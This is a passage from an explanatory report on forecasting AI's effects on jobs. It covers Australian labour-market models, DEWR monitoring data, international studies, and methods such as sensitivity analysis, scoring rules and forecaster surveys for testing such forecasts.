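The agency asked GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023, to rate from 0 to 1 how far AI could automate or augment each task in each occupation. The modelers used these ratings to estimate that AI could eventually do an average of 13% of tasks and assist with about 55%. In the model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and reaches that potential by 2050. The three scenarios differ only in the timing of adoption.

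| Scenario | When adoption reaches half of its potential | Employment compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at once | 2033 | Sharpest dip, then a stronger rebound |
| Health, education and government adopt later | 2033 in most industries, four or five years later in these | Shallower dip, smaller long-run gain |
| Augmentation first | 2030 for augmentation, 2035 for automation | Two smaller dips, then a recovery |

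Employment keeps growing in all three scenarios, but for some years it grows more slowly than in the baseline, and the shortfall is largest around the middle of the transition. By 2050 employment is higher than in the baseline. The agency presents these paths as illustrations and doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will add or replace.

The five occupations that lose the most jobs by 2050, relative to the baseline, are general clerks, receptionists, accounting clerks and bookkeepers, sales and marketing professionals, and a group that combines systems analysts with programmers. The largest gains go to cleaners and laundry workers, nurses and midwives, business administration managers, construction and mining laborers, and hospitality workers. The model doesn't include regions within states, so it doesn't project jobs for them. The agency used the 2021 census to calculate how exposed each region's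 workers are to AI, but a region with many exposed clerks could still gain jobs if its mines or building firms expanded.

Two assumptions explain much of the dip and the recovery. According to Jobs and Skills Australia, wages in the model adjust gradually and workers can't change occupations instantly. The modelers also treat all the time that AI saves as displaced labor. If AI saves a clerk two hours a day, employers in the model need two hours less of the clerk's work, and the clerk can't use that time for other tasks in the same job. This conflicts with the scores, because the agency asked GPT-4 to rate augmentation that raises productivity or quality "without reducing the amount of labour required".

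Under these assumptions, almost any labor-saving technology would probably produce a dip and then a recovery. The agency checked its results against research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which also finds a period of adjustment and then a recovery. This agreement is weak evidence because the modelers built the projections on Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework.

The modelers also assumed that AI costs nothing and that only Australia adopts it. The first assumption makes the estimated gains too large, and the second leaves out any business that Australian exporters would lose to foreign competitors that use AI.

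CoPS economists Janine Dixon and James Lennox reached broadly similar results with exposure scores from the International Labour Organization. Their simulation, described in *These jobs will thrive* (The Conversation, 2025), projects higher unemployment during the transition, little change in total employment by 2050, and faster growth in profits than in wages.

### How firms choose between people and AI

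In the Jobs and Skills Australia projections, the modelers set the pace of adoption in advance. Lennox and Dixon later built a model of 45 industries and 97 occupations in which firms choose the cheapest way to do each task. The cost of work that takes an unaided person one hour is

- *w* if a person does it alone
- (*w* + *a*)/*g* if a person does it with AI
- (*r* + *b*)/*m* if equipment and AI do it without a person

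Here *w* is the hourly wage and *r* is the cost of the equipment. The AI services cost *a* or *b*, and *g* and *m* measure how productive each method is on that task.

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $40 an hour to check invoices. AI services that cost $4 an hour let the clerk check 1.5 times as many, so the work the clerk used to do in an hour costs $29.33. Equipment and AI that work without the clerk cost $36 an hour and are 1.2 times as productive as the clerk alone, so the same work costs $30. The firm therefore gives the clerk AI. If the clerk's pay rises to $44, the work costs $32 with the clerk and AI, and the firm automates the task instead. Lennox and Dixon find this effect across the economy, where AI raises wages relative to equipment prices and so encourages further automation.

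Input-output tables contain no AI industry, so Lennox and Dixon model AI services as a combination of inputs from industries that the tables do contain. They assume that imported machinery such as computer chips makes up 35% of the cost, telecommunications 21%, software development abroad 20%, electricity almost 13%, and local computer services 10%. This avoids the problem that an old table records almost no purchases of generative AI.

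### A much larger economy, with the same number of jobs

Lennox and Dixon compare Australia in 2050 with and without generative AI and treat the difference as the effect of roughly two decades of adoption.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real GDP | 100 | 129.8 |
| Real consumption | 100 | 116.2 |
| Total employment (fixed by assumption) | 100 | 100 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 34.5% | 40.7% |
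| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| Tasks that people do with AI | 0 | 46.7% |
| Tasks that AI and equipment do alone | 0 | 9.1% |

About a third of the GDP gain (10.1 percentage points) comes from doing tasks more productively, and most of the rest comes from additional buildings and equipment. Lennox and Dixon fix the rate of return on capital, so the model supplies as much capital as firms want at that return. Australians have to save more to pay for it, so consumption rises by only 16.2%. Lennox and Dixon question whether the world would save enough if other countries were investing in AI too.

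Labor's share of the economy falls to 52.4%, but the economy is 29.8% larger, so workers as a group earn roughly 13% more. Income from capital rises by more than 50%. Pay increases for nearly every occupation, with keyboard operators a slight exception.

Employment shifts moderately between occupations, from a 22% fall in the worst-affected clerical and sales jobs to a 13% gain in some blue-collar jobs. By comparison, in the decade to 2024, seven of the 97 occupations shrank by more than 15% and 21 grew by more than 50%. The net changes are small compared with the underlying movements, shown here in thousands of workers.

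| Occupation group | Labor saved by AI and equipment | Extra labor as output grows | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Machinery operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
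| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Laborers | −133 | +185 | +52 |
| Total | −4,684 | +4,684 | 0 |

In Lennox and Dixon's model, AI and the additional equipment save the labor of about 4.7 million people, or 27% of the workforce of 17.3 million, and growing output employs the same number. The totals match because the model holds total employment fixed. If the economy absorbed only nine-tenths of those workers, the unemployment rate would be about 2.7 percentage points higher, but the model doesn't include unemployment. It also leaves out the transition, so it can't be used to estimate how long a displaced clerk would take to become a carpenter.

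The clerical losses and blue-collar gains are therefore more informative than the unchanged total, but they depend on how readily workers change occupations, which Lennox and Dixon also had to assume.

A version for an American state would also need migration in place of the fixed workforce.

### How much each task gains

Lennox and Dixon use exposure scores to set how many tasks AI helps with, but they also need to assume how much it helps. If AI were free and full automation impossible, the share of an occupation's tasks on which AI made workers more than *x* times as productive would be

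1 − (1 − *S*)^(*x*^(−α))

*S* is the augmentation score, and a smaller α means more tasks have very large gains. When *x* is 1, the formula gives *S* for any α, so the exposure score provides no information about α. Lennox and Dixon set α to 5 and also test 3 and 7, because there is little evidence for any particular value.

The table shows what these values imply for an occupation with the average augmentation score of 0.64, and the model's results for the whole economy.

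| α | Median gain on tasks that AI helps with | Tasks on which AI at least doubles output per worker | Tasks augmented, whole economy | Tasks automated, whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.1 times | 0.8% | 42.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 3% | 46.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 12% | 48.4% | 11.7% |

When α falls from 7 to 3, the number of tasks that use AI changes fairly little, but the GDP gain more than doubles. Across all of Lennox and Dixon's tests, the gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%. Raising the usual elasticities of substitution from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points.

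The evidence on task-level gains doesn't show which α is best. A median gain of about 20% fits the typical workplace experiment, and 40% is within the range of controlled studies. Matching the much larger speedups in data on how people use Anthropic's models would require an α below 3, at least for some occupations.

The forecasts also depend on an assumption about how much the tasks that AI can do alone overlap with those on which it helps people most. When the overlap is strong, firms usually choose augmentation and automate only 4.9% of tasks, compared with 12.5% when it is weak. The overlap also affects which occupations lose jobs, whereas changing α mostly scales every occupation's gain or loss. The forecast ranking of occupations is therefore more reliable than the size of the changes, provided that the assumed overlap is about right.

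### Other forecasts that separate industries

Lennox and Dixon compare their results with two international studies. In one, Filippucci and colleagues model AI as a productivity gain for each industry. They estimate that over a decade it would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. In their medium-speed scenario, the gain is 0.86 points a year in Canada, the economy in the group most like Australia's. Lennox and Dixon's GDP gain works out at 1.3% a year.

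Part of that gap arises because Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption would never exceed 80%. Scaling their Canadian estimate up to full adoption gives about 1.1%. The two studies are then fairly close, but both start from ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI, so an error common to those ratings would affect both.

Bekkers and colleagues model trade between countries and assume that AI lowers the costs of both trade and production. They combine each industry's occupations into three skill groups. In their model, exports grow by around 10% for primary goods and 30% for a broad group of services. Lennox and Dixon assume that foreign demand for all Australian exports rises by 10%, which they consider conservative given these results.

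Neither approach follows individual occupations the way the Australian models do. Insurers employ both clerks and software engineers, and a single productivity gain for the whole industry can't show whether AI replaces one group and creates work for the other. The American state forecasts described earlier are even simpler. They either adopt national assumptions about AI or let the user choose the size of the productivity gain.

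### Australian employment since ChatGPT

In July 2026, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) set up a way of monitoring AI's effects. DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) sorts occupations into five groups by their Jobs and Skills Australia automation scores. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Employment in the most exposed fifth was slightly lower in February 2026 than two years earlier.

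These figures don't isolate the effect of AI. The least exposed fifth includes care workers for elderly and disabled people, and health and care services have expanded since the pandemic. Clerical work was already shrinking as a share of employment before ChatGPT.

DEWR therefore also fitted a statistical model to quarterly data on 355 occupations since 2015 to test whether the relationship between exposure and job growth changed after November 2022. In an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average, quarterly job growth was about 0.14 percentage points lower than the earlier pattern implied. Over 13 quarters, that left employment about 2% lower than expected. The estimates for individual quarters become more negative over time, which is consistent with employers adopting AI gradually.

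The result is fragile, however.

| Change to DEWR's test | Estimated effect of exposure |
| --- | --- |
| None | Negative, statistically significant |
| Leave out the pandemic years | Smaller, not significant |
| Start measuring a year after ChatGPT | More negative, significant |
| Use older American exposure scores | Smaller, not significant |
| Use scores based on how people use Anthropic's Claude | About zero |
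| Measure hours worked | Similar, just short of significant |
| Measure job advertisements | Positive, not significant |

The data on job advertisements are the hardest to reconcile with an AI effect, because employers can stop advertising long before they reduce staff. But advertisements rose sharply after the pandemic and then fell at every level of exposure to AI, so the years just before ChatGPT may not reflect their normal pattern.

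Broader indicators also show little disruption. Unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026, higher than in late 2022 but below any level in the decade before the pandemic. The share of workers who had started with their employer in the previous three months fell from 5.5% in late 2022 to 4.2%, but higher interest rates could explain that drop. Unemployment used to be much lower among people who had worked in the occupations most exposed to AI than among those from the least exposed. That gap had almost closed by late 2025, though it had begun to narrow before ChatGPT's release.

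Programmers don't fit the forecast so far. Employment of programmers, Australia's largest software occupation, has risen 25% since November 2022, to 199,000. Jobs and Skills Australia's scores place them in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and the projections put them among the occupations with the largest employment losses by 2050. The projections could still prove right, since they run to 2050.

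Lennox and Dixon's newer model will forecast too few programming jobs if businesses want much more software when its price falls, as Bessen's American figures suggest. The model assumes that businesses buy software and other inputs in fixed proportions to their output, so a bank doesn't order more software when it becomes cheaper. Business demand for software therefore barely responds to price, apart from a shift between local and imported software, and higher productivity reduces the number of programmers needed. CoPS describes the 2025 model as broadly similar in structure, so the same could apply to it.

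### The United States and Europe

Most foreign studies also find little effect on total employment so far, according to DEWR's review. Gimbel and colleagues (2026) found no clear disruption in the American labor market, and Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no significant fall in exposed occupations in Denmark.

The evidence of harm mostly concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, even after they accounted for events at individual firms. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found a small negative effect, limited to young workers in highly exposed occupations. Klein Teeselink (2025) found some losses in Britain, mostly among younger workers.

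These findings can be consistent with the studies that find no overall effect. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces the occupation's employment by only about 1%, which would be easy to miss. Any loss could also grow for years as fewer beginners become experienced workers.

Whether AI caused the decline is less clear. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work could explain it, because many of the exposed occupations can be done from home, and employers may prefer experienced staff for remote jobs.

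Australian evidence on young workers is thinner. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of older workers since late 2022, partly because their population grew quickly, and unemployment among young graduates is low by past standards. DEWR's survey data are too limited to analyse young workers in particular occupations in detail. Using linked government records, Gross (2026) found that hiring and pay in exposed occupations were no worse overall, but found some signs of lower hiring among younger workers in those occupations.

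### What these comparisons can test

Studies like DEWR's can test a main prediction of both Australian models, that exposed occupations will fall behind others, but they can't test whether AI has changed total employment. If AI reduced jobs equally in all 355 occupations, DEWR's estimated effect of exposure would be zero. If clerks became carers, the gap between occupations would widen without any change in total employment, as happened with relocated jobs in Greenstone's comparison of counties.

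The comparisons also can't show most of the change that Lennox and Dixon predict. In their results, labor equivalent to about 11 million workers, roughly two-thirds of all work, moves out of tasks that people do without AI. Much of it moves to AI-assisted tasks in the same occupations, so an accountant who does half the job with AI is still counted as an accountant in employment statistics. Net movement between the eight broad occupation groups is only about 290,000 people, or 1.7% of the workforce, over two decades.

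DEWR's measure of how fast the mix of occupations is changing would have trouble detecting such a small shift. The measure fell from 5.9% of workers in the November 2022 quarter to 5.5% in February 2026. In the United States, the mix of occupations changed by only about a tenth over the decade to 2024, so a quarterly figure above 5% probably consists mostly of survey error and seasonal changes that later reverse. The lack of faster change is good evidence against a sudden upheaval but gives little information about a gradual one.

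The forecast dip in total employment will be harder to check because, in the Jobs and Skills Australia scenarios, it is largest in the 2030s, too far ahead for a reliable baseline.

### Do the 2025 exposure scores still fit?

The scores are based on GPT-4's ratings of task descriptions that Australian statisticians had last updated in 2013. The agency assumed that firms would use the AI available when the tasks were scored to its full potential. It also gave every task in an occupation the same weight, so a surgeon's paperwork counts as much as the surgery. Lennox and Dixon warn that nobody has systematically checked scores of this kind against how firms have since used AI.

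Different methods can give the same occupation very different scores. Judges and other legal professionals score 34 out of 100 on the Australian automation scale but 92 on an American measure by Felten and colleagues, which counts any use of AI without separating augmentation from automation. University lecturers score 43 and 90. DEWR has good reasons to prefer the Australian scores for studying job losses, but of the three sets it tried, only the Australian scores gave a significant result.

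Jobs and Skills Australia says its scores are for comparing occupations and do not estimate the percentage of tasks AI could automate. Lennox and Dixon nevertheless treat an automation score of 0.31 as meaning that AI could automate 31% of an occupation's tasks if it were free and firms could not use it to augment workers instead.

Child care center managers have exactly that score. GPT-4 gave a high rating, 0.7, to only one of their eight tasks, keeping records and accounts. The other seven scored 0.2 or 0.3, and the agency interprets a low rating to mean that AI could automate very little of the task, if any. By that interpretation, AI could automate about one-eighth of the job rather than almost a third. The model later reduces the automated share to account for the costs of AI and competition from augmentation, but the figure it starts from may be too high.

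However, GPT-4's ratings probably underestimate what AI will be able to do in much office work by 2050, because AI has improved since GPT-4. In 2025 the agency described AI agents as an emerging technology that would mostly automate structured, low-risk tasks, but the developers in the GitHub study were already using autonomous agents to write software, which is neither routine nor simple. The ratings also leave out most of what robots might do.

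Whether this matters depends on how economists use the scores. DEWR notes that better AI would distort its comparison only if it changed the ranking of occupations. If every score rose by the same proportion, DEWR's comparison would give the same result, but Lennox and Dixon's model would forecast more automation and a larger GDP gain. Clerks will probably still rank above cleaners, but the order among clerks, programmers, lawyers and accountants is much less certain. A wrong order there could hide a real effect on employment or suggest one that doesn't exist.

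DEWR plans to add newer scores as they become available. It will also have to convert its existing scores, because the Australian Bureau of Statistics is replacing the occupation categories they are based on and will resume publishing the data under the new ones. As with the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' reclassification, a break in the figures may have little to do with AI.

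## Which tests and alternative methods would improve such forecasts?

Most of the AI job forecasts described so far consist of one number or a few scenarios, and the analysts rarely said what evidence would show that a forecast was wrong. Analysts could improve these forecasts without a new kind of model. They can run a model over the plausible range of every uncertain input and publish the spread of results. They can also put a forecast on record with named statistics and dates, so that someone can score it later.

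### Varying every uncertain input

Systematic sensitivity analysis turns uncertainty about a model's shocks and elasticities into confidence intervals for its results. Horridge and Pearson describe methods for doing this in *Systematic Sensitivity Analysis with Respect to Correlated Variations in Parameters and Shocks*. The modeler has to state how likely different values of the inputs are, and whether a high value of one tends to come with a high value of another.

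The labor demand formula used earlier for a single industry is simple enough to show what this adds. If labor makes up 60% of costs and σ is 0.5, a labor productivity gain of *g*% changes employment by

*g* × (0.6η − 0.8)%

Suppose an analyst believes that the elasticity of demand, η, lies between 0.5 and 2, and that AI will raise productivity by 2% to 20%.

| Productivity gain | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
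| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −1.0% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| 10% | −5% | −2% | +4% |
| 20% | −10% | −4% | +8% |

The result ranges from a 10% loss of jobs to an 8% gain, and its sign changes when η passes 1.33, whatever the productivity gain. If every value in both ranges is equally likely and the two inputs are independent, the average result is a loss of about 0.6%, the chance of a loss is 56%, and 90% of results fall between −6.3% and +4.7%.

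An analyst who fixed η at its midpoint of 1.25 and varied only the productivity gain would get a range of −0.1% to −1.0%. This range would make a small loss look more certain than it is, because the analyst didn't vary η, the input that matters most. Young and colleagues' range for AI developers in Colorado has the same limitation, since they didn't vary REMI's elasticities.

The results also depend on the assumed probabilities. An analyst might reasonably treat η values of 0.5 and 2 as equally far from 1, since one is half of 1 and the other is double. Spreading the probability that way raises the chance of a loss from 56% to 71%. Alternatively, the biggest productivity gains might come in industries with the most elastic demand, as may be happening in software. In the extreme case where productivity gains and demand elasticity rise together exactly, the average result becomes a gain of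 0.8%. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these versions, but publishing the assumptions at least lets readers argue about them.

### A regional model with 136 uncertain elasticities

Real regional models have far more inputs. Mary, Phimister and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the sensitivity of CGE models*, used a CGE model of Aberdeen and the surrounding Scottish countryside to simulate moving European Union rural funds from diversification projects, such as tourism, to farming. There were few regional estimates for the 136 elasticities they tested, so they drew each one at random 550 times from a normal distribution centered on their best guess, with a standard deviation of half that guess.

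They then sorted the runs by farm output, divided them into two groups, and tested whether each elasticity's values differed between the groups. The values differed for 66 of the 136 elasticities, although about 14 would pass such a test by chance. They classed 17 as critical, including trade elasticities for financial services and food processing, which a modeler of farm policy might not have thought to check. A state agency could use the same method to find the few elasticities that deserve expensive research before it forecasts the effects of an AI law.

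Mary and colleagues also compared three ways of calculating the spread. The first varied all the elasticities, and the second only the influential ones. The third, Gaussian quadrature, replaces random draws with a few carefully chosen values. The table gives the average change in employment, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | All elasticities | Influential elasticities only | Gaussian quadrature |
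| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | −0.01% (0.17) | 0.00% (0.12) | 0.00% (0.001) |
| Farming | +2.89% (2.94) | +2.98% (1.54) | +3.26% (0.04) |
| Rural industry | −0.08% (2.23) | +0.09% (1.10) | −0.01% (0.07) |
| Rural services | −0.61% (2.30) | −0.59% (1.69) | −0.67% (0.04) |

The farming gain is similar in all three columns, but the largest standard deviation is more than seventy times the smallest. A reader shown only the last column would think the forecast was almost certain. Part of the large spread in the first column could come from random draws that produce negative trade elasticities, which mean that customers buy more from a supplier that raises its prices. With a normal distribution this wide, about 2% of draws are negative, so a set of 136 contains about three negative elasticities unless the modeler discards them.

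Total employment hardly changes in any column, largely because the model assumes full employment for unskilled workers. Varying the elasticities doesn't test that assumption, so the analyst has to rerun the model with a different labor closure. Mary and colleagues ran a similar test on the closure for money from outside the region, and changing it made no difference to their results.

Sensitivity analysis also can't produce an outcome that the model rules out. No range of elasticities would have let the NAFTA models predict growth in products that the countries had never traded. Only comparing forecasts with actual outcomes can reveal that kind of error.

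### Putting a forecast on record

*Production networks and epidemic spreading* is a good example of a recorded forecast. Released on May 21, 2020, it used an input-output model of the British economy to forecast that the first COVID-19 lockdown would leave second-quarter GDP 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate was 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30%, and the median of other institutions' forecasts was 16.6%.

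The model follows 55 industries day by day. An ordinary input-output model would stop steel production if steelmakers lost their canteens, because it treats restaurant services as a required input. To avoid this, the researchers had industry analysts rate which inputs each industry could do without for two months.

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) then examined whether the forecast had been right for good reasons or by luck. The researchers reran the model with different shocks and production rules. Severe shocks combined with rigid production rules made the modeled economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks with flexible rules produced too small a recession. Several combinations in between matched the total, so the accurate total doesn't prove that either the shock or the production rule was correct.

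Forecasting individual industries was a harder test. The original forecast missed by 14 percentage points on average, and the revised model by 12. The revised model did well for most industries but badly for vehicle manufacturing and air transport. Pichler and colleagues also found that an industry's output multiplier only roughly predicted how a shock to that industry would spread.

This success is little evidence that AI forecasts are reliable. More than half of the quarter had passed by May 21, the shock was enormous, and the main result was for GDP rather than jobs. By contrast, the forecast loss of 40,000 jobs in Colorado is a little over 1% of the state's employment, and an ordinary recession could easily mask a change of that size.

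A useful record for a forecast like Colorado's would therefore separate the possible sources of error. It would include the expected cost of compliance and a way to measure it, for instance a survey of affected firms. It would include an employment baseline for each sector from a named federal data series. It would also specify the comparison states, statistical method and dates for estimating the law's effect. If compliance then cost half as much as expected, anyone with the model could rerun it with the true cost, as Dixon and Rimmer did with trade and technology in USAGE. The remaining error would show how well the model itself had performed.

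Forecasts with ranges also need a scoring rule that doesn't reward vagueness. A common one for 90% ranges, in which a lower score is better, is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance between the range and the outcome

In the labor demand example, the range from −6.3% to +4.7% scores 11 if the outcome falls inside it. The analyst who varied only productivity and published −1.0% to −0.1% would score 0.9 if the outcome fell inside that range. But if employment fell by 2%, the narrow range would miss by 1 percentage point and score 20.9. A single score could reflect luck, so the rule is most useful for organizations that make many forecasts, such as the South Coast air district.

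### Fitting a model to differences between places

A modeler can choose elasticities that make the model reproduce a measured effect of AI, instead of borrowing them. Huang (2025) did this with 722 American commuting zones in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. The method is close to the one Acemoglu and Restrepo used for robots, but it replaces their robot counts with surveys of firms' AI adoption in the United States and Europe.

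Between 2010 and 2021, employment and pay fell in zones with more AI adoption relative to other zones. Huang's estimate implies that one more adopting firm per thousand lowered a zone's employment rate by about 0.75 percentage points relative to other zones. Future AI adoption did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2010, which makes it less likely that the adopting zones were already in decline.

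To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model of zones that trade with one another and chose its parameters to match the regional estimates. In the model, if AI saves 27% of the cost of the tasks it takes over, one more adopting firm per thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points. For savings below 30%, the effect ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points. The displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect only when savings are small.

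The regional data don't settle whether AI adds or removes jobs nationally, which depends on the cost saving. The 27% saving is Acemoglu's figure from experiments with generative AI, whereas the adoption data cover older technologies, including driverless warehouse vehicles. The model reproduces the regional estimates exactly because Huang chose the parameters to make it do so. Testing the model requires data that weren't used to fit it. For example, one could fit it to employment alone and check its prediction for wages.

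Another of the model's results is hard to believe. Output rises by 2.3% to 5.5% when one more firm in a thousand adopts AI, while Aghion and Bunel's baseline gain for the whole economy over ten years was 6.8%. Huang assumes that one firm in 100,000 used AI at the start and solves the model with equations suited to small changes. A hundredfold increase, to one in a thousand, is probably too large for those equations.

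The method also leaves out much of what a state would want to know. Its model assumes that all industries adopt AI to the same extent and that people can't move between zones, so it omits the migration that drives REMI's long-run results. But unlike any of the forecasts for AI laws, it starts from a measured effect on employment.

### Simulating individual workers

Agent-based models simulate individual people and firms that follow rules, without requiring markets to clear. Project Iceberg applies this approach to AI and work. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated workforce of 151 million people in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties, matched to more than 13,000 AI tools through a list of 32,000 skills. The project's team includes people from the North Carolina General Assembly and Utah's Office of AI Policy.

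The published index measures the value of work that AI tools could technically do. That work is worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion, compared with 2.2% when counting only technology occupations, where adoption is most visible. In Tennessee the figures are 11.6% and 1.3%. Chopra and colleagues state that the index doesn't predict job losses or the pace of adoption, and they leave simulations of adoption to later work.

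The index has been checked in two ways. The first check found that 85% of common career moves are between occupations that the model rates as similar in skills. The second sorted states into three groups by exposure in technology jobs and again by use of Anthropic's Claude, and the groupings agreed for 69% of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. Neither check involves employment, and the second covers only the 2.2% figure for technology jobs. The larger figure, which would worry a state like Tennessee, has had no comparable test.

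GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5% of the differences between states in the larger index. Chopra and colleagues see this as a sign that ordinary statistics miss a hidden risk, but it would also be true of an index unrelated to economic outcomes. State scores are also close together. Iowa scores 12.2% and Virginia 12.5%, while Ohio is listed as both 11.8% and 11.3%, so the ranking of states is uncertain.

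Chopra and colleagues suggest using the index to update job multipliers, such as the assumption that one construction job supports 1.8 others. That would require knowing how many supplier jobs AI removes, but the index measures only what AI could do.

Agent-based models of whole economies have a better record, though not on jobs. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes a model by Poledna and colleagues that represents the Austrian economy at full scale and was competitive with standard statistical and equilibrium models on out-of-sample data. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended such tests to 38 countries. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, its model predicted consumption well, but none of the models compared predicted investment well. AI is changing investment more visibly than any other part of the economy,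 so a model that can't predict investment may do poorly on data centers.

### Asking forecasters

People can weigh factors that no model includes, such as how regulators or unions might react to AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected numerical forecasts, with rules for judging them later, between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

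The median economist expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 61.0% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. Much of that decline comes from an aging population. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the 2050 share would be 55.0%. Comparing this fast scenario with one of slow AI progress, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. The economists were very unsure about the fast scenario, with a pooled 80% range for 2050 from below 45% to about 65%.

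The experts disagreed mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive. This fits the labor demand example, in which the elasticity of demand mattered more than the size of the productivity gain.

The survey has weaknesses as a forecast. About 3% of the experts invited completed it, and Karger and colleagues reweighted only the economists' answers to correct for this. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, not on employment 25 years ahead. The participation rate also counts unemployed people who are looking for work, so a clerk who loses a job to AI and applies for others doesn't lower it. The earliest forecasts are for 2030, so nobody has been able to check them yet.

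Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has forecasts for earlier dates. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. Its median forecast is that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. When the project began, according to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the forecast for 2035 was a fall of about 3%, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%.

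The questions about occupations specify a federal data source and how they will be resolved if the government redefines an occupation, the problem that distorted the bureau's own evaluations. The forecasts also differ from exposure scores, and later employment data will show which predicted better. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low, but forecasters expect robots to replace more of them by 2035.

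Metaculus attributes most of the forecast decline to AI, partly because the bureau's projections already account for an aging population. That is plausible, but the gap could also reflect the chance of a recession or lower immigration. Metaculus has asked separate questions that assume AI stops improving, which should help isolate AI's share. It cautions that these questions have longer time horizons than most of those behind its track record. Its state forecasts cover only Washington and run through 2027.

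Some surveys ask for forecasts that nobody can check. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 52% of a panel of more than 100 economists and labor market experts expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the following year, while 35% expected a net gain. Checking who was right would require knowing what employment would have been without AI. A forecast of the number of customer service workers on a given date would have been easier to check.

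### Watching the job data

Monitoring has the advantage of measuring employment directly, but it makes no predictions. Linking a change in employment to AI still requires a comparison, and DEWR's results in Australia showed how much such comparisons can depend on the choice of scores and dates.

Karger and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark but no strong link to firms' adoption of generative AI. They also cite Davis's finding that American sectors highly exposed to AI have added jobs more slowly than the rest of the economy since late 2022, while their wages have not fallen. This could mean that wages are slow to adjust, or that firms are keeping experienced workers and hiring fewer beginners. A model that forecasts both jobs and pay for each occupation could help distinguish these explanations.

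Australia comes closest to meeting the requirements for such a test because it has the Jobs and Skills Australia projections and DEWR's monitoring. With projected ranges for 2028 and 2030, DEWR could score the model within a few years and judge whether the recent rise in the number of programmers is already a forecast error.
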